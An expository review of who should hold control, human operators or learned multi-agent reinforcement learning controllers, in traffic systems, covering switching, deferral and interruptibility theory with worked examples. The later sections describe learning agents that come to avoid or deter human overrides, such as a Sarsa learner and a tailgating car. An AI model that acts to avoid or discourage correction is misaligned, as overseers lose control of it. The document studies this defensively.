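# Who should hold control, human operators or learned agents, in transport systems run by multi-agent reinforcement learning

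## The question of priority between human operators and learned traffic controllers

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) trains several software controllers, called agents, at once by trial and error in an environment that they all change. Researchers have used it to time traffic signals, set motorway speed limits and steer groups of vehicles. Most of this work happens in simulators, though learned agents have set speed limits for real drivers on a stretch of Interstate 24 in Tennessee. People still supervise the roads where agents work, and decision priority is the question of whose choice takes effect when a person and an agent would act differently.

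Suppose two cars collide at rush hour just past a junction and block a lane leading out of it. An agent sets the junction's signals every five seconds. An operator watching the wreck on camera from a control room can see that the cars released by the next green will have nowhere to go. Should the agent or the operator control that green? If the operator does, should she keep control for one green, for the hour until the tow truck leaves, or whenever she disagrees with the agent?

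### How agents learn to run signals

*Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) uses the usual method. The controller observes the traffic, takes an action such as extending or changing a phase (a combination of red and green lights that lets compatible streams move together), and receives a reward, a number based on delay, throughput or queue length. Training adjusts the controller's policy, the rule (usually a neural network) that turns observations into actions, to increase the total reward.

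Chu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Large-scale Traffic Signal Control*, give a version concrete enough to try on the crash. For each incoming lane their agent reads two numbers: how long the first vehicle has waited, and how many vehicles are approaching within 50 m of the junction. Every 5 seconds it selects one phase from a list of feasible ones, and the software forces 2 seconds of yellow whenever the lights switch. The reward at junction $i$ is a cost with a minus sign, summed over the incoming lanes $l$:

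$$r_i = -\sum_{l}\left(\text{queue}_l + a\cdot\text{wait}_l\right)$$

In one experiment, the weight $a$ on waiting time was 0.2 vehicles per second. The penalty for a lane with six queued cars, the first of which has waited 30 seconds, is 6 + 0.2 × 30 = 12.

Both of those readings cover lanes leading into the junction, and the wreck is on a lane leading out. Chu and colleagues also give each agent its neighbours' readings, but these cover only the last 50 m before the next junction. A wreck further back would show up indirectly, as a queue that fails to shrink under green, and a policy trained on ordinary queues may well give a long queue more green time. Sensors on the exit lanes would close this gap, but someone has to anticipate each such gap.

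Other designs give the agent more information. In *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Traffic Control* (2025), each agent in a three-by-three grid receives 64 numbers about traffic and 15 about the state of its own signals and its neighbours', then picks one of eight phases. All nine agents share one policy and train on a single team reward, the sum of their local rewards.

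A single controller for a whole road network is impractical because the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of junctions. Chu and colleagues' test grid had 25 junctions with five phases each, which makes $5^{25}$, or about $3\times10^{17}$, joint actions. Using one agent per junction avoids this problem but introduces non-stationarity. When an upstream agent's policy changes during training, the traffic that reaches the downstream junction changes too, so an action that used to work in a given situation may now give a different result. Chu and colleagues reduced this effect by giving each agent its neighbours' latest policies as extra input and by giving less weight to rewards from distant junctions.

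The standard formal model is the Markov game, or stochastic game, which Zhou, Liu and Tang (2023), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write as the tuple

$$\langle N, S, A^1,\dots,A^N, R^1,\dots,R^N, p, \gamma\rangle.$$

$N$ is the number of agents and $S$ is the set of states the road network can be in. $A^i$ is the set of actions open to agent $i$. $R^i$ is that agent's reward, which depends on the current state, everyone's actions and the next state. The function $p$ gives the probability of each next state given the current state and everyone's actions, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The agents affect one another through $R^i$ and $p$, and no separate symbol represents the operator with the camera.

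*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles Control* (Hua, Qi and colleagues, 2023) treats each vehicle as an agent whose environment includes the other vehicles and the signals. It describes real-world deployment as still in its early stages.

In a simulation of 30 junctions in Monaco, average delay at junctions was 23.5 seconds per vehicle under Chu and colleagues' best learned method, against 65.5 under a simple greedy rule that gives green to the phase with the most approaching traffic. But the three other learned methods in the test all earned less reward than the greedy rule, and the researchers called for extensive caution before anyone uses such controllers on real streets.

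### The people who can step in

"The operator" is shorthand for several people with different powers. Under the *Traffic Operations Manual* (2026) of Caltrans, California's transport department, control-room operators watch cameras and the California Highway Patrol's dispatch log, check reported crashes, coordinate with response teams and post warnings on message signs. A signal system engineer works with the incident staff to coordinate changes to signal timing. The Highway Patrol controls traffic at the crash scene, while Caltrans manages the wider corridor. So even with no learned agent involved, the operator who sees a blocked lane may have to ask the engineer to change the signals.

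Police can also take over a junction completely. Wisconsin's Department of Transportation allows officers who do so during an incident or special event to put the signals into flashing mode, so no agent is choosing green lights.

Vehicles involve more kinds of human operator. In some automated cars, a driver sits behind the wheel and must take over when the system requests it. Driverless fleets have dispatchers, who decide where vehicles go and when to pull them off the road, and remote staff, who deal with individual vehicles in trouble. Remote staff do two jobs that are easy to confuse, remote driving and remote assistance. Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), a magazine from the engineering society SAE, gives the example of a vehicle that needs to pass something in its way. In remote driving, a person drives the vehicle past the obstacle, while in remote assistance the person sends instructions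 and the software carries out the manoeuvre.

The British standards body distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving mainly by safety-critical intervention. In BSI (2023), remote assistance can include giving the vehicle a new goal, but it excludes driving, taking over when the automation fails, and any immediate safety-critical intervention. Remote driving includes safety-critical intervention from beyond line of sight, and the 2022 edition of the vocabulary explicitly gave the remote driver authority to overrule the automated system. A company that says people "support" its vehicles remotely may therefore mean that those people have priority over the software at every moment, or that they have almost none.

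### The claim that priority is unresolved

Zhou and colleagues surveyed multi-agent reinforcement learning in nine fields, and they discuss priority in one paragraph at the end of their pages on smart transportation. They write that accidents and surges of vehicles can cause jams that are hard to manage through signals alone, which makes human intervention necessary. They also consider it critical to give the human driver control when a self-driving car meets a hazard that its training did not anticipate. The best priority between people and agents, they write, "remains an unresolved issue".

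The paragraph asserts these claims without citing a study, and the paper reports no test of them. Even if new signal timings cannot clear a jam, it doesn't follow that a person should choose the timings. The person may instead need to send a tow truck, close a ramp or put up a detour sign, and the agent might still control the signals well in the meantime. The claim about hazards assumes that someone in the car is ready to drive, which is false for a robotaxi, and that someone or something has noticed that the hazard lies outside the agent's training.

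Their later section on mixing people with MARL names four difficulties, and these help to explain why the question is hard:

- Human intervention is itself a source of non-stationarity. The Markov game has a fixed number of agents, and a person who steps in changes how the system behaves. People also set the rewards, and will want to change them as their needs change.
- Human behaviour varies with place, culture and belief. Existing models of it mostly ignore the effect that machines have on people (an operator who has watched an agent do well for a month may watch it less closely).
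- The systems are heterogeneous, with people in different roles, different sensors, different software, and decisions that fall at different intervals.
- Joint actions multiply with every participant, and research on scaling has counted only the machines.

Zhou and colleagues don't estimate the size of any of these effects. Intervention matters most directly in the crash, because when the operator turns a light green at one junction, she changes the flow of cars to the next, where another agent is still acting on what it learned without her.

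Sabir, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Large Multimodal Agents for Intelligent Transportation Systems*, reviewed 42 groups of studies on transport systems built around large language models and similar software. They would leave final authority with "specialist systems or accountable humans" rather than with such models. MARL signal controllers count as specialist systems, so this position doesn't settle whether the agent or the operator should have priority. The evidence for giving language models more authority is thin in any case, because none of the four groups of studies on signal control and public operations got beyond simulation.

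### Five ways to share the decision

Control rooms and fleets can share control between people and machines instead of always ranking one above the other, and most ways of doing so predate learned agents. For the Federal Highway Administration's *Design of an ITS-Level Advanced Traffic Management System* (1996), a panel of engineers and human-factors specialists sorted 113 functions of a future control room. They gave 40 to people alone, 28 to people with machine support and 29 to machines alone. In the remaining 16, which included selecting the best traffic control option, machines would do the analysis and a person would make the final decision. These allocations are expert judgements from a time when automation was much weaker. The project's researchers also visited about two dozen working control centres, and their findings there are more informative than the panel's allocations.

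In the most cautious arrangement, the agent only advises. It shows the operator a suggested signal timing, and the current timing stays in place until she sets a new one herself. Her attention therefore limits how fast the system can respond.

Under one arrangement, the agent proposes an action, which takes effect as soon as a person approves it. One centre in the Federal Highway Administration study ran its changeable road signs this way. The software recommended about 200 changes an hour, or one every 18 seconds, and the workload was unacceptable. Once the operators had seen that the software was almost always right, they let it act first and kept the power to correct it afterwards. The workload would be heavier for traffic signals, because an agent that picks a phase every 5 seconds makes 720 choices an hour at one junction, or 21,600 across 30 junctions. Many of those choices would just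 keep the current phase, but nobody could meaningfully approve the rest one by one. Approval could still work for rarer decisions, such as switching a whole corridor to a different timing plan.

That centre had moved to the arrangement in which the machine acts and a person may override it. The same study covered Dutch motorways, where operators could override the automatic lane signs but rarely did. The signs may have been good, or the operators may have stopped looking for errors, and the number of overrides doesn't show which. Overrides can also fail when the operator is alert. At another centre, an operator made extensive manual changes to signal timings, but a scheduled change of plan erased them without warning. Overrides therefore need a stated duration, so that operators know how long their changes will last.

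Alternatively, the agent can act on its own and ask a human for help when needed, as driverless vehicles do. Under guidance from the industry consortium AVSC (2023), a vehicle in circumstances it wasn't designed to handle brings itself to a "minimal risk condition", such as a safe stop, and can then request remote assistance. The remote assistant advises the vehicle but doesn't directly control it. This takes much less human attention than constant monitoring, except when many vehicles ask for help at once, as robotaxis did in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025.

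Finally, fixed rules can limit both operators and agents. Chu and colleagues constrain only the agent, with a forced yellow and a list of feasible phases. In the Dutch motorway system, a central computer had to approve every sign change, and software also checked the sign patterns that operators composed. Such rules can be combined with any of the other arrangements, and they handle foreseen errors even when the operator and the agent are both wrong. But they can also misfire, as when a support system at one site misidentified maintenance work in a closed lane as a wrong-way driver and shut the road.

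Another option is to give the person and the agent different decisions. In *SIGMA* (2026), a signal controller with priority for emergency vehicles, people set the weights on competing objectives and the agent picks the phase. An operator can state her priorities in ordinary language, which a language model interprets for the controller. In the crash case, she would ask for priority for the ambulance's approach and never choose a green herself, so she would not have to keep up with the five-second clock. This doesn't help if the agent has wrong information about the road, because changing the weights won't clear a queue that cannot move.

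### Default, trigger and judge

People arguing about control often conflate three questions: who decides by default, what triggers a change of control, and who judges that the trigger has occurred. Two people can agree that a learned agent should run a junction on ordinary days and that a human should take over after a crash, but still disagree about who judges that a crash has occurred.

The default assignment of control governs nearly all operating hours and decisions, including the first minutes of every emergency, before anyone has reacted.

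The triggers for manual control can be written as a list. The Lakewood Police Department's *Manual Traffic Control and the Use of Temporary Control Devices* (2010) authorises officers to switch signals to manual at collision scenes and fires, when signals malfunction, in congestion from special events, in bad road conditions due to weather, or when a patrol supervisor directs it. An officer can check nearly all of these by looking around. Nobody at the roadside can check the trigger in Zhou and colleagues' paragraph, "a hazard not anticipated during training", and the agent may have no way to detect it either.

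If the agent judges when a human should step in, it has to recognise the limits of its own competence. In AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman says the safety problem with remote assistance is a vehicle that should have called for help but is "driving confused without realizing it". He considers frequent calls a cost problem. Separate detection software could make the judgement instead, but in the 1996 study automatic incident detection produced so many false alarms that operators usually ignored its displays and relied on their cameras, even when this overloaded them. Detection has improved since, and CEDR, the association of European road authorities, expects it to give control rooms a greater role, but reports that they generally respond to stopped vehicles after hearing from police, traffic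 officers or the public.

So the person judging the situation often learns of the crash second-hand. Caltrans defines detection time as the time between an incident and the first report of it, and notes that this figure typically goes unreported because the actual time of the incident is often unknown. Throughout that time, the agent at the junction keeps choosing green lights, regardless of the operator's power to override it.

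## Theory of when control should pass from an agent to a person

An operator who can override an agent still has to decide whether a given crash justifies taking over. Intervening takes her time, changing the signal plan disturbs traffic for a while, and her plan may be no better than the agent's. Several research groups treat the choice of who acts now as separate from the choice of which light to turn green. Their models are good for identifying which factors belong in the decision about who acts, but much less useful for estimating the values of those factors for a rare event.

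### Choosing the controller before the action

*Learning to Switch Among Agents in a Team* (Balazadeh, De and colleagues, 2022) models a team of people and machines in which one member has control at a time. At each time step, a switching policy picks the controller, $d_t$, based on the state of the road, $s_t$, and the previous controller, $d_{t-1}$. The chosen controller then picks an action, $a_t$, by its own policy, and the road moves to a new state. The researchers call this a two-layer Markov decision process, since the upper layer picks the controller and the lower layer produces the action. A Markov decision process is a Markov game with only one decision-maker.

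Each step has a cost with three parts:

$$c_e(s_t,a_t)+c_c(d_t)+c_x(d_t,d_{t-1})$$

The first part, $c_e$, is the cost on the road, such as delay. The second, $c_c$, is the cost of having that controller in charge, which for a person might reflect her time. The third, $c_x$, is the cost of switching between controllers. The objective is to find the switching policy with the lowest expected total cost over an episode of $L$ steps.

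If the designer knows how every controller behaves and how the road responds, the solution comes from working backwards. Let $v_t(s,d)$ be the lowest expected cost from step $t$ to the end, when the road is in state $s$ and controller $d$ was last in charge. Then

$$v_t(s,d)=\min_{d'}\Big[c_c(d')+c_x(d',d)+\sum_a p_{d'}(a\mid s)\big(c_e(s,a)+\mathbb{E}[v_{t+1}(s',d')]\big)\Big]$$

where $p_{d'}(a\mid s)$ is the probability that controller $d'$ takes action $a$ in state $s$. The value after the last step is zero, so the software solves the last step first, then the one before it, and so on back to the present. The comparison covers everything that follows from a change of control, including the cost of changing back. A person who would pick a slightly better green right now may still be the wrong choice if the agent would need control again a minute later.

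### The break-even point for one crash

In an example with invented figures, a crash blocks the lane leading out of a junction. Each minute of blockage adds 60 vehicle-minutes of delay under the agent's plan and would add 35 under the operator's. Switching plans adds 150 vehicle-minutes, perhaps because the new timings put the junction out of step with neighbouring junctions for a few cycles. If the operator could take over instantly, she would save 25 vehicle-minutes per minute of blockage and offset the delay from switching after 150 / 25 = 6 minutes.

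In fact she needs 4 minutes to look at the cameras, work out a plan and enter it, and the agent runs the junction in the meantime. For a crash that lasts $m$ minutes, the handover costs $60\times4+150+35(m-4)$, against $60m$ for leaving the agent alone. The handover is cheaper only if the crash lasts more than 10 minutes. In general, with a delay of $w$ minutes, a switching cost $K$, and costs per minute of $c_A$ for the agent and $c_H$ for the human,

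$$m > w+\frac{K}{c_A-c_H}.$$

If the control room takes another 5 minutes to learn of the crash, the delay is 9 minutes and the threshold rises to 15 minutes. Misjudging the operator's skill can change the threshold even more. If her plan would actually lose 50 vehicle-minutes per minute instead of 35, the threshold with a 4-minute delay is 19 minutes, and many crashes that seemed to justify a handover no longer do.

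Balazadeh and colleagues' model has no term for the 4 minutes. The new controller acts in the same step in which the switching policy picks it, and they leave differences in reaction time between people and machines out of scope. A designer could add a countdown to the state, which would make the problem larger but not change its type. They also leave out cases in which a person takes control on her own initiative. That is a bigger gap for traffic, because a control-room operator with an override button can do this.

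### Learning the costs from experience

The first version of the paper, *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans* (2020), starts from the case where the human's policy is known. The method in the published version drops that requirement and instead learns, over many episodes, how each controller and the road behave.

The algorithm, UCRL2-MC, keeps counts of what each controller did in each state and what happened next. It uses the counts to estimate the probabilities of those actions and outcomes, and it puts a confidence region around each estimate, with wider regions where data are scarce. Before each episode, it finds the switching policy that would have the lowest cost if the true probabilities were the most favourable ones inside those regions. This optimism leads it to try controllers with little data. It runs that policy for one episode, adds the new observations to the counts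 and repeats.

The guarantee concerns regret, the total extra cost compared with the best switching policy. After $T$ steps, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the regret is with high probability at most of the order of

$$L\sqrt{|A|\,|S|\,|D|\,T}+L\,|S|\sqrt{|A|\,T},$$

where $|S|$, $|A|$ and $|D|$ are the numbers of states, actions and controllers. Since the total grows with $\sqrt{T}$, the average extra cost per step shrinks towards zero, but slowly. To cut the bound on the average to a tenth takes a hundred times as much experience.

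For a single team, this bound is no better than that of UCRL2, a standard general-purpose algorithm, and the two algorithms performed about equally in simulation. The bound improves on UCRL2's when many teams work in similar surroundings and pool what they learn about the road. With $N$ teams, the part of the bound that comes from learning the road then grows with $\sqrt{N}$ instead of $N$. A city could benefit by pooling crash data from hundreds of junctions, but the theorem assumes independent teams, and neighbouring junctions are not independent because they send cars to each other.

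Balazadeh and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated three-lane road, with a formula in place of a human driver. The formula estimated the penalty for each of the three cells ahead, with random error, and steered towards the lowest. The machine driver had been trained for empty roads. Over 20,000 episodes of 10 steps each, the algorithm learned to give control to the machine in light traffic and to the simulated human in heavy traffic. When the researchers removed the penalties for human control and for switching, the algorithm chose the human more often in heavy traffic, so the division of control depends partly on penalties that someone has to set.

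A simulator can easily produce twenty thousand episodes, but a junction with one lane-blocking crash a week would take about 385 years to produce as many. The regret guarantee is also weaker than it may seem, because it sums losses over all hours of operation. If crashes take up one minute in ten thousand, the algorithm can pick the wrong controller in every crash for years with little effect on its average regret. While the algorithm is learning, its optimistic exploration also amounts to an experiment on the people stuck behind the crash.

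### When nobody knows how long the crash will last

The break-even formula also depends on the length of the incident, which nobody knows at the start. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that four in five crashes clear in 5 minutes and the fifth takes an hour, so the average is 16 minutes. An operator who starts to take over at once in every crash loses 125 vehicle-minutes in each short crash and saves 1,250 in each long one, an average gain of 150 per crash. Starting a handover at once is therefore better on average, although the typical crash is far too short to justify one.

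The operator can do better by waiting and taking control only if the lane is still blocked after 5 minutes. She then stays out of the short blockages and saves 1,125 vehicle-minutes in each long one, an average of 225 over all crashes. Elapsed time would therefore be a better trigger here than the first report of a collision. This assumes that each minute of waiting adds the same delay, and waiting looks worse if the queue is about to spill back into the next junction.

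The two-layer model can represent all of this if its state includes how long the lane has been blocked. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011), which first appeared in 2002, addresses a different unknown, the time a person takes to reply. It describes software assistants that a research group at the University of Southern California used for more than six months to reschedule meetings and fill speaking slots. In the first design, an assistant that had learned to leave a decision to its user waited indefinitely for an answer while the other participants sat in the meeting room. The researchers added a five-minute limit, after which the assistant decided alone. One assistant then wrongly cancelled the group's weekly meeting when the limit expired. Another put off a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

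Their remedy was to plan a whole sequence of transfers in advance. Take the plan "ask the person, wait up to $b$ minutes, then let the software decide". Its expected value is

$$\int_0^{b}P(t)\,[Q_H(t)-W(t)]\,dt+[Q_A(b)-W(b)]\int_b^{\infty}P(t)\,dt,$$

where $P(t)$ is the probability density of a reply at time $t$, $Q_H$ and $Q_A$ are the expected quality of the person's and the software's decisions, and $W(t)$ is the cost of having no decision until $t$. A plan can also include a step that buys time at a price. For meetings this was a postponement. At a junction, it might be a temporary plan that holds traffic further upstream while the operator gets ready. In the example that the researchers worked out, buying time was most useful when the chance of a reply was middling, since a very slow person will not answer anyway and a quick one doesn't need the extra minutes.

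Scerri and colleagues prove that the software should take the decision back if, at some point, the expected loss from further waiting exceeds the advantage of the person's judgement. If the loss per minute doesn't rise and the chance of a reply stays constant, software that was right to ask should keep waiting. The junction in the example fits this case fairly well, because the agent keeps running the lights and each minute of waiting loses the same 25 vehicle-minutes. But when a robotaxi stops in a traffic lane to wait for remote assistance, the queue behind it grows and each further minute causes more delay. Its plan should probably end with a move it can make alone, provided it has a safe one.

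### Whether the person actually steps in

A right to override is of little use if the operator is looking at another screen. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) accounts for this when deciding who should have control by including $p$, the probability that a human override takes effect when the machine hasn't asked for one. The paper uses $p$ instead of modelling trust, fatigue and workload explicitly.

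Let $\Delta$ be the future cost that human control would save and $h$ the cost of the attempt. An override is worth attempting only if $p\Delta\ge h$, or

$$\Delta\ge\frac{h}{p}.$$

In the crash example $h$ is 150. If the operator has only a one in two chance of stepping in, the saving has to reach 300 vehicle-minutes, which takes 12 minutes of her control, and the threshold rises from 10 minutes to 16. (This counts a single attempt. She could try again.)

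The machine can also ask for a handover, at an extra cost $a$, and in the model the person then always takes control. Banik and Hovakimyan show that when $p$ is below $h/(h+a)$, relying on the person to step in unprompted never minimizes cost, so the machine should either keep control or ask. This supports having the agent alert operators in a busy control room, but it assumes the agent can tell when it is doing badly.

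A test of the rule used a simulated drone that had to descend to a set height within 3 seconds. A second controller, which corrected errors faster but incurred a higher penalty, stood in for the human. The table gives averages over 1,000 runs.

| Who had control | Total cost | Switches | Time under "human" control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine throughout | 45.6 | 0 | 0% |
| "Human" throughout | 43.2 | 0 | 100% |
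| "Human" whenever the error was above a fixed limit | 55.3 | 0.92 | 41% |
| Optimal switching rule | 40.5 | 1.8 | 56% |

The rule that handed over control whenever the error got large did worse than never switching. It ignored both the cost of switching and the chance that the person would not respond. A road authority might well write the same type of rule for traffic, such as "call the operator when the queue passes 300 metres". Banik and Hovakimyan tried only one error limit, however, and they leave tests with people to future work. Their result shows that a badly chosen limit can be worse than never switching, but a better one might have done fine. The optimal rule also had the advantage of using the exact value of $p$, which on a real system someone would have to estimate from past overrides.

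### Training an agent for the part it will keep

Learning to defer began with classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories, such as camera images with and without a crash. The system either answers or passes the case to a person. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) traces the version that counts the expert's own mistakes to work by Madras and colleagues in 2018. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) gives the best rule when the expert's reliability changes over time: defer exactly when

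$$\alpha_t(x)\ge\max_y P(y\mid x).$$

The left side is the probability that the expert is right about case $x$ at time $t$, and the right side is the probability that the software's best guess is right. If the software gets 80% of such images right and the operator gets 90%, she should decide. If her accuracy falls to 75% by the end of a night shift, the software should decide.

This rule treats each case separately. At a junction, however, each green changes the queue for the next decision, and moving control back and forth has drawbacks. *Reinforcement Learning Under Algorithmic Triage* (Straitouri, Singla and colleagues, 2021) extends the idea to such sequences. Its triage policy decides whether the person or the machine acts in each state. This policy is trained together with the machine's own policy, because a machine that will handle only some of the states should use its limited capacity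 on those. Balazadeh and colleagues, by contrast, treat the machine's policy as fixed.

For each state, the method estimates the total expected cost from then on if the machine acts next and if the human acts next. It gives control to whichever has the lower estimate, except for a small share of random choices during training. The first stage of training uses only recordings of the human working alone. In the second stage, the two work together, which lets the machine learn how the human behaves after a switch.

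Three simulations used a three-lane road. In one, the simulated human overlooked cars and the machine overlooked grass. The pair did better than either alone, with the machine in control about 45% of the time. Another simulation added a penalty for machine control to represent a driver who wants to keep driving. The machine's share of control fell to about 25%, and the machine took over to avoid dangerous spots.

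The remaining simulation is the most relevant to an operator who has to take over quickly. In it, the human overlooked cars for one step just after taking control. A comparison method, whose machine policy was frozen before the second stage, handed over control to avoid a stone, and the distracted human steered into a space marked as dangerously close to another car. The jointly trained machine had learned to keep control at that point. Experiments with real drivers measure how long such lapses last, but even this simple simulation shows why data on people working alone can mislead: an operator who runs a junction well all morning may run it badly in her first minute after a handover. The theory of Balazadeh and colleagues can also cover this by letting each controller's behaviour depend on who had control before, though this adds more quantities to learn.

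The method needs a lot of data about people. In the simulations, it had the exact human policy during the first stage, and the theory assumes a perfect estimate of that policy. The method used 60,000 recorded episodes, then up to 200,000 live ones. A road authority could generate that many episodes only with a simulated operator, and the results would be only as good as the simulation.

Joint training may also have a side effect that Straitouri and colleagues do not test. In the second stage, the agent's policy changes only in states where the agent has control. If the triage policy leaves crashes to people, the agent gets hardly any practice with them. When the operator is busy with another crash, the agent would then be a worse substitute than one trained to run the junction alone. A designer who uses triage should keep a separate fallback for that case.

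### When the agent doesn't know that it is lost

All these comparisons need an estimate of how well the agent will do, and that estimate is least reliable under distribution shift, when conditions differ from those in training. Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*. In their setting, an agent that has mastered its training tasks meets unfamiliar ones and can call an expert, but is penalized for each call. The rule for when to call must be set in advance, without any practice with the expert or the new tasks.

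The researchers compared 23 methods for deciding when an agent should ask an expert for help. They tested the methods in 19 simulated environments, including mazes, video games and robot-arm tasks, with programs as the experts. Some methods asked for help when the agent's confidence in its chosen action was low. Others used a detector trained to notice unfamiliar inputs. One asked at random, at a rate the researchers had tuned beforehand.

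No method for deciding when to ask for help came first in more than 3 of the 19 environments, and asking at random beat more sophisticated methods in several of them. These results give little support to the hope that an agent will know when to call the control room. Better rules are possible, since one trained with access to the expert and the test conditions did substantially better in 10 environments. Rules trained this way also worked better in 15 of the 19 when they could use the raw observations as well as the agent's internal signals. Danesh and colleagues suggest that an agent trained only to act alone doesn't develop useful information about its own uncertainty. If this carries over from video games to junctions, the trigger for a handover should rely more on cameras, exit-lane sensors and crash reports than on the agent's confidence.

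Relying on the operator's judgement of the agent may not be safe either. Danesh and colleagues chose not to use people as the standard for good calling decisions because, they argue, a person finds it hard to tell exactly when an AI agent needs help, though they don't test that claim. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) starts from a related problem, which is that an agent often has information about the consequences of its actions that its supervisor can't observe. At the junction, the agent has a reading for every incoming lane and the operator can see the wreck, but each lacks the other's information, so neither can work out the difference between 60 and 35 alone.

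Missing information damages these models more than a shortage of training data does. Without exit-lane sensors, an agent can get the same readings from a blocked exit as from an ordinary rush-hour queue. If the switching policy uses those readings too, it represents both situations as a single state $s$ and cannot learn to treat them differently, however many episodes it trains on. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* has another form of this limit, because it allows the expert to change but assumes that the relation between the system's observations and the right answer stays fixed. A crash on the exit lane violates that assumption, because the correct green signal changes while the readings stay the same.

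### Several agents and one operator

A road network has many agents and few people to take over from them. Recent work has begun to extend deferral to groups of agents, mostly outside transport. In *Adaptive Collaboration with Humans* (2026), several language-model agents work on one problem in rounds. Each decides independently whether to answer or defer, and all that defer adopt the human expert's answer, which the framework treats as authoritative. One answer is enough because the agents share the problem, but five junctions around a crash need five different timings, and the operator can be wrong about any of them.

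Other models treat the human's attention as scarce. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), agents share one person who answers their questions, and an agent can keep looking for the missing information after asking. A junction agent, for example, might learn from a sensor that the exit lane has cleared before the operator gets to its question. In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026), experts come and go and their skills change, so the system learns to choose among those available. Its decisions are still separate predictions, with no queue carried over from one to the next.

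In transport, switching models have been applied to single vehicles. *Flip Co-op* (2025), an earlier paper by Banik and Hovakimyan, applies their approach to a vehicle following a set path and leaves networks and teams with several people to future work. *A Hierarchical Signal Coordination and Control System* (2025) comes closer to the problem of a traffic management centre. An upper layer sets a coordination strategy for the junctions, each junction's agent loads one of three learned policies to match, and that policy picks the phase. This resembles the two-layer model of Balazadeh and colleagues, but the upper layer can choose only among learned policies. A designer could easily add the operator to the model as a fourth option, but to evaluate that option, the designer would have to know how the agents at surrounding junctions respond to the traffic the operator sends them.

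## Theory of what an override does to the other learning agents

When police hold a junction on red, traffic at the junctions around it changes within a minute or two. If the agents controlling those junctions are still learning, the changed traffic becomes part of their training data, even though nobody has overridden their signals.

In an example with invented rewards, junction A normally sends a stream of cars along the main road to junction B, where a long green lets them through. While police control A, the stream stops, so a long green at B keeps the side street waiting while the main road is empty. A short green at B works fairly well whether or not police control A.

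| Choice at B | Reward when A runs normally | Reward when police hold A |
|---|---|---|
| Long green | 10 | 2 |
| Short green | 8 | 8 |

Suppose police hold A 30% of the time and nothing in B's readings shows it. B's agent learns the average reward of each choice, which is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6 for the long green and 8 for the short one. It settles on the short green, even on ordinary mornings, when the long green would earn more.

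An override at one junction can also affect other agents through training. *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Traffic Control* uses a shared policy and a team reward, so data from an overridden junction would change the policy at all nine junctions, and a queue held by a police officer would lower the reward of agents that had chosen well. Each agent also observes how long ago its neighbours' signals last changed. If police held a signal for ten minutes, the neighbouring agents would probably receive a value far outside their training data, unless the designers had simulated such holds.

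### Safe interruptibility for one agent

The theory began with a single agent that a person could stop. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and a person then has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. These shutdowns give the robot more incentive to stay indoors, though its designers still want it to fetch the boxes.

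In their formal version, an override mixes the agent's own policy $\pi$ with an imposed policy $\pi^{INT}$:

$$INT^\theta(\pi)(a\mid s)=\theta_t I(s)\,\pi^{INT}(a\mid s)+\big(1-\theta_t I(s)\big)\,\pi(a\mid s).$$

Here $I(s)$ is 1 if the operator calls for interruption in state $s$ and 0 if she doesn't, and $\theta_t$ is the probability that the agent obeys at time $t$. An agent is safely interruptible if, for any $I$ and any interruption policy $\pi^{INT}$, some sequence of $\theta_t$ that rises to 1 still lets it learn a policy that would be optimal if nobody ever interrupted it again. The sequence starts below 1 because an agent that was always interrupted in a given state would never learn what its own actions do there.

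The learning rule determines whether an agent meets this definition. Q-learning, a standard method, keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After a step that brings reward $r$ and leads to state $s'$, it moves the estimate towards

$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a').$$

Q-learning updates its value estimates as if the agent will take its best action next, even if an operator is about to impose a worse one, so interruptions don't lower the estimates. Another standard method, Sarsa, uses the action that actually comes next, including an imposed one. A Sarsa agent therefore learns lower values for states in which people interrupt, and it may avoid them. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. They repair Sarsa by drawing the next action in the update from the agent's own policy.

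Earlier work leaves open whether methods that search directly for a good policy can be repaired as easily as other learning methods. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that methods which judge a policy only by the total reward it collects, such as evolution strategies, create an incentive to avoid overrides. The agent might steer towards states where people override less, or pick actions that don't trigger an override.

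None of this helps junction B, because nobody interrupts its agent. Even with Q-learning, that agent would compare 7.6 with 8 and choose the short green.

### Safe interruptibility for many agents

*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Both cars learn from a reward for reaching their destination quickly and a small penalty for being too close to the car in front. Adam, in the front car, often takes control to brake, but not when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a collision. Since Adam's braking slows both cars, Bob's car learns to tailgate despite the small penalty, even though Bob never interrupts it. When Adam later wants to brake for snow, he doesn't dare. His override still works mechanically, but the tailgating deters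 him from using it.

The single-agent definition doesn't carry over, because it compares the learned policy with an optimal one. With several agents, the best policy for each depends on the policies of the others, and learning may never settle. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore define dynamic safe interruptibility in terms of individual learning steps. It has two conditions:

- Some sequence $\theta_t$ that rises to 1 still lets the agents try every action in every state infinitely often.
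- Given the agents' current estimates, the state and the action, the probability of each possible update is the same whatever the value of $\theta$:

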